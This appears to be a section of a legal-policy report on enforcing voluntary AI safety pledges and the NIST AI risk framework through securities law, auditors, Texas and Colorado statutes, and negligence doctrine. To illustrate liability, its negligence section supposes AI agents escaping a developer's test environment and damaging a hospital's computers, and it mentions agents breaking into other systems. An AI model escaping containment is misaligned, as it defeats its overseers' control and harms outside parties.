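Securities law protects investors, who can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to the value of its shares and they lost money because they relied on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also bring its own cases. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company all have listed shares, so a false claim in an annual report that they had complied with the accord could be expensive. If the truth came out and a company worth $1 trillion lost 5% of its value, its shareholders would lose $50 billion. They could claim only the part of the loss that the false statement caused, but even a small part would far exceed the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53.

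The standard is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because investors who bought them can sue over an important false statement in the company's registration documents without proving that it intended to mislead them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that OpenAI postponed its own listing. Warnings like Anthropic's make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told about the danger, but they do not protect a company that falsely says it already has an auditor.

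Courts are less receptive to complaints that a company broke its stated ideals. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned for breaching the ethics code the company had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. Judges might treat much of the September accord the same way. The dated promises from December are closer to statements that a court can judge true or false.

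An auditor's professional standards could also give the accord some force. An American accountant who gives a formal opinion needs suitable criteria and enough evidence, and can lose a licence for signing without them. A developer that hired such an accountant would have to open its records or accept a critical report. But the accord also allows an "evaluator", who might not belong to a licensed profession. There is also no generally accepted standard for auditing whether an AI company can control its models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an undemanding firm may win the work.

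In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors because careful firms will otherwise lose business to careless ones. The auditor's firm would benefit from such rules, but the incentive to be careless is real.

There is no reported case of anyone using FTC law, securities law or auditors' standards to enforce either White House pledge. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, but the claims were not about safety. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack comes closest, since it alleges that the company's public assurances about testing were deceptive under state law.

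### Do pledges prevent laws or prepare them?

Critics of voluntary pledges fear that governments will accept them as a substitute for law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Defenders reply that a pledge lets companies try out a practice before lawmakers require it.

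The signatories' statements mostly support the defenders. The six companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to write their measures into law, though they risked very little by referring so vaguely to future laws. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the accord only a start. Both men had reasons to say so, since Amodei has long argued for regulation and Zuckerberg was defending a pact without penalties to a sceptical press.

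The politicians' statements suggest the opposite. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, and Nextgov's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report and that consensus had proved "elusive". These reasons would explain why Congress had no bill ready, but if Johnson had wanted one, he could have asked his committees to start with the four layers that the companies had just accepted.

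The Biden White House was much clearer about its intentions. When it announced the 2023 pledge in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order came three months later, so the pledge did not prevent it, but the legislation never came. We cannot tell whether Congress would have passed it without the pledge, because Congress has also failed to pass AI laws on subjects the pledge did not cover.

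State law gives the defenders better evidence. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them, so legislators could describe an existing practice instead of inventing one. Something similar could happen with audits. If the six signatories meet their deadlines, by February 2027 they will be paying for safety teams and outside auditors, while Amazon, Microsoft and others may not be. The signatories may then want their competitors bound too, like the companies in Parrillo's interviews that had already paid to follow guidance. They would probably want a law that requires no more than they already do.

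## The NIST risk framework as a legal defence and a standard of care

The federal standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Texas and Colorado legislators have since written it into law as part of a defence for companies accused of breaking state AI rules, whereas the White House pledges have no statute behind them. Even in a state with no AI law, a jury in an injury lawsuit could use the framework to help decide whether a company took reasonable care.

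### What NIST recommends

In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a set of slides, NIST calls the framework a "voluntary resource". The framework divides the work into four functions. A company decides who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), works out how people will use a system and whom the system could harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure"), and decides which to deal with first and how ("manage"). *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, counts 72 subcategories under these functions. In one, NIST recommends having a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

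In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to invented facts, and suggests more than 200 actions. Like the framework, it is voluntary. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, a profile reflects its user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources, so two companies can follow the same profile and do quite different things.

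Neither document sets a threshold for compliance. NIST advises developers who face catastrophic risks to stop work safely until they can manage those risks, but each developer judges for itself whether it has reached that point. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt but compliance hard to prove.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can sue. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

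A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing (such as having staff attack its own model), by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a company that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the "most recent version" of the NIST profile or with another recognised framework. Even full compliance with the profile does not provide this defence if the attorney general finds the violation first.

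Suppose a software firm's sales team sets up a hiring tool to reject applicants over 50, and the firm's auditors find out. To use the defence, the firm would first need dated records showing that its own review uncovered the violation. It would then have to show substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's guidance, but the act does not define "substantial". Counting completed actions would be a poor test, because NIST expects companies to choose among them. The firm would do better to produce a document that lists each relevant risk, the action it took and its reasons for omitting other actions.

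A similar phrase has already caused difficulty in cybersecurity law. In *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon warns that plaintiffs may argue that a security programme "conforms" to a framework only if it complies fully. The word "substantially" in the AI act makes that argument harder, but a court would still have to decide how much compliance is enough.

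The defence will probably have a limited effect. It mainly helps a company whose employees broke the law without its knowledge, because a company that meant to break the law would not need an audit to discover the violation. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. In *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* (2025), the lawyers Ferraro and Saber expect the act to subject many companies to regulatory review but few to punishment.

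Frontier developers have even less reason to adopt the profile just to get this defence. The act does not require them to prevent catastrophic accidents, and the attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which would rule out penalties for most accidents during testing. But a developer that already follows the profile for other reasons gets the defence with little extra effort.

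The same legislature barred its new AI council from issuing binding guidance but made a federal guidance document part of a legal defence.

### The Colorado defence that nobody used

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was stricter. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Businesses that deployed such systems had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework or a comparable standard. The framework was also part of a defence, which the table compares with the Texas one.

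| | Texas act | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| When a risk framework matters | Only if an internal review found the violation | Always |
| Accepted frameworks | Latest NIST generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | Latest NIST framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent, or one the attorney general designates |
| Degree of compliance | Substantial | Full, on the wording of the act |
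| Must the company fix the violation? | Not for this defence, though a fix within 60 days prevents a suit | Yes |
| Who must prove the defence | The act does not specify | The company |

Colorado's defence applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected job applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law could ignore it.

Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law with Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) explains that lawmakers first postponed the act from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on amendments. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the company argued among other things that the act would force developers to change their models' answers to match the state's views. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that the US Justice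 Department filed its own complaint on 24 April. Three days later, a magistrate judge halted enforcement with the agreement of Colorado's attorney general.

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mentions neither NIST nor any other risk framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the main change as a move from managing risk to informing consumers. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Because the new law doesn't require risk management, lawmakers had little reason to keep a defence based on it. Companies instead get 60 days to fix most violations, a right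 that expires in 2030.

The court's order also covers the replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. The NIST defence therefore seems never to have protected anyone.

In a cover letter to its draft rules, the attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Businesses often complain that guidance binds too tightly, but this guidance favoured them, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted it to be binding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions, and asked the office to write it into the rules.

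### Negligence and the custom of an industry

Someone who suffers harm can sue for negligence without any AI statute. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury for which the law allows compensation. The NIST framework is mainly relevant to whether the defendant took reasonable care. A court may admit the framework as evidence, but ignoring it does not prove negligence.

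The framework could also help prove industry custom. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) wrote that companies and others generally regard its four functions as leading industry best practices. Under the usual American rule, following custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

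Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand expressed the underlying rule as a formula. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the resulting loss. Suppose outside tests would cost a developer $5 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so a careful developer would run them even if none of its competitors did. If they cut the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, they would reduce the expected loss by $2 million, and skipping them might be reasonable. Nobody has reliable figures for accidents with frontier models, so a jury would rely on expert witnesses and on published standards such as NIST's.

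Suppose AI agents escape from a developer's test environment and damage a hospital's computers. The hospital could cite NIST's advice on switching off misbehaving systems and show that nobody at the developer was watching the agents overnight. The developer could produce its risk register, test reports and a table matching both to the NIST profile. These documents would help, but under *The T.J. Hooper* the hospital could reply that constant monitoring was cheap compared with the danger, whatever the profile recommended.

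The hospital might find better evidence in the leading developers' own safety frameworks and practices. NIST wrote for every organisation that uses AI, including small businesses, while those frameworks contain more specific measures for the most capable models. If three competitors monitored their agents around the clock, that would be a closer comparison than a general recommendation. But there are few frontier developers and their practices differ, so the hospital may find it hard to prove that an industry custom exists.

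Courts hearing negligence claims also often refuse compensation for financial losses, such as a day's lost sales, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A developer may argue that a hacker who misused its model, rather than the developer, caused the harm.

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight industry custom should have. Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues concluded in a 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation, that developers who fall short of the industry's leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. In medicine, custom largely defines the standard of care. Bryan Choi, a law professor, argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Malpractice*, that such a standard suits ordinary software work, where experts disagree about good practice, but that AI developers have not yet earned the same latitude. His caution seems right for frontier models,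 because a standard based on custom would let a few competitors decide how careful they all had to be.

In 2025 Dean Ball, who later worked on the Trump administration's AI policy, proposed that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that meet their safety standards. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would give developers much more certainty than the NIST framework can, but people harmed by a certified model could lose their claim even if the standards were too weak. Ohio has offered similar protection in cybersecurity since 2018. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes that companies there with appropriate security controls have a defence against tort claims after a data breach. The Texas AI act has no equivalent defence against private suits.

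No well-known court ruling has used the NIST framework to decide whether an AI model's developer was negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let negligence and product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the case settled before a jury could decide what reasonable care required. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws, so the court may not decide that question either.

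### Fixed and moving references

A legislature that cites a standard must choose between a particular edition and whatever edition is current. Texas and Colorado both chose the latest version. A Texas cybersecurity law similarly refers to a "current version" of several NIST documents. If Texas had instead named the July 2024 profile, companies would know exactly what to follow, but the defence would still depend on a text NIST wrote before AI agents were breaking into other organisations' systems.

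When a state law refers to the latest version of the NIST framework, federal officials can change the law's effect by revising the framework. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The 2023 edition has a separate category for workforce diversity and inclusion. If NIST deleted that category, a company could ignore it and still comply with the latest version.

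The consequences would have been greatest in Colorado, whose 2024 act was about discrimination. Companies could have relied on a framework from which federal officials had removed material on inclusion. The act accepted other frameworks only if they were at least roughly as strict as its own requirements, but it placed no such condition on NIST's, so Colorado would have had to amend the law to reject a weaker edition.

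In Texas, the effect depends on which document NIST changes. The defence refers to the generative AI profile, while the Action Plan's instruction refers to the framework. If NIST revised only the framework, the defence would still refer to the unchanged profile. Companies could still choose the revised framework, because the act accepts any recognised alternative.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework. Its website still presents the same four functions, although NIST could delete the disputed references without changing the functions. In the 2023 edition, NIST expected to complete a formal review by 2028. The one revision the White House has ordered is therefore political and does not reflect new research on how to test or control advanced models.

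Even a well-founded revision would raise a question of timing. Suppose a Texas company breaks the law in March, discovers the violation in May through an internal review that follows the current profile, and goes to court in October. If NIST publishes a new edition in July, the act does not make clear which edition applies. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives companies a year to adapt to a revised framework, and Texas could copy that rule.

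Some state courts also doubt that a legislature may adopt federal rules that do not yet exist, because doing so gives lawmaking power to people the state's voters did not choose. Referring to federal rules in an optional defence is probably safer from this objection than referring to them in a duty, because nobody has to use the defence. Legislatures can also require a state official to approve a federal text first, as California did in SB 53. This adds delay but lets the official reject a bad revision.

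Lawyers can avoid most of this problem in a negligence case, because the jury asks what a careful developer would have done at the time and can consider the 2023 framework, a later edition, or research that NIST has never mentioned. If NIST deleted a sensible precaution for political reasons, a plaintiff could still argue that a careful company would have taken it. The standard of care can therefore change as fast as knowledge about AI safety, though a developer may not learn what the standard required until years after an accident.
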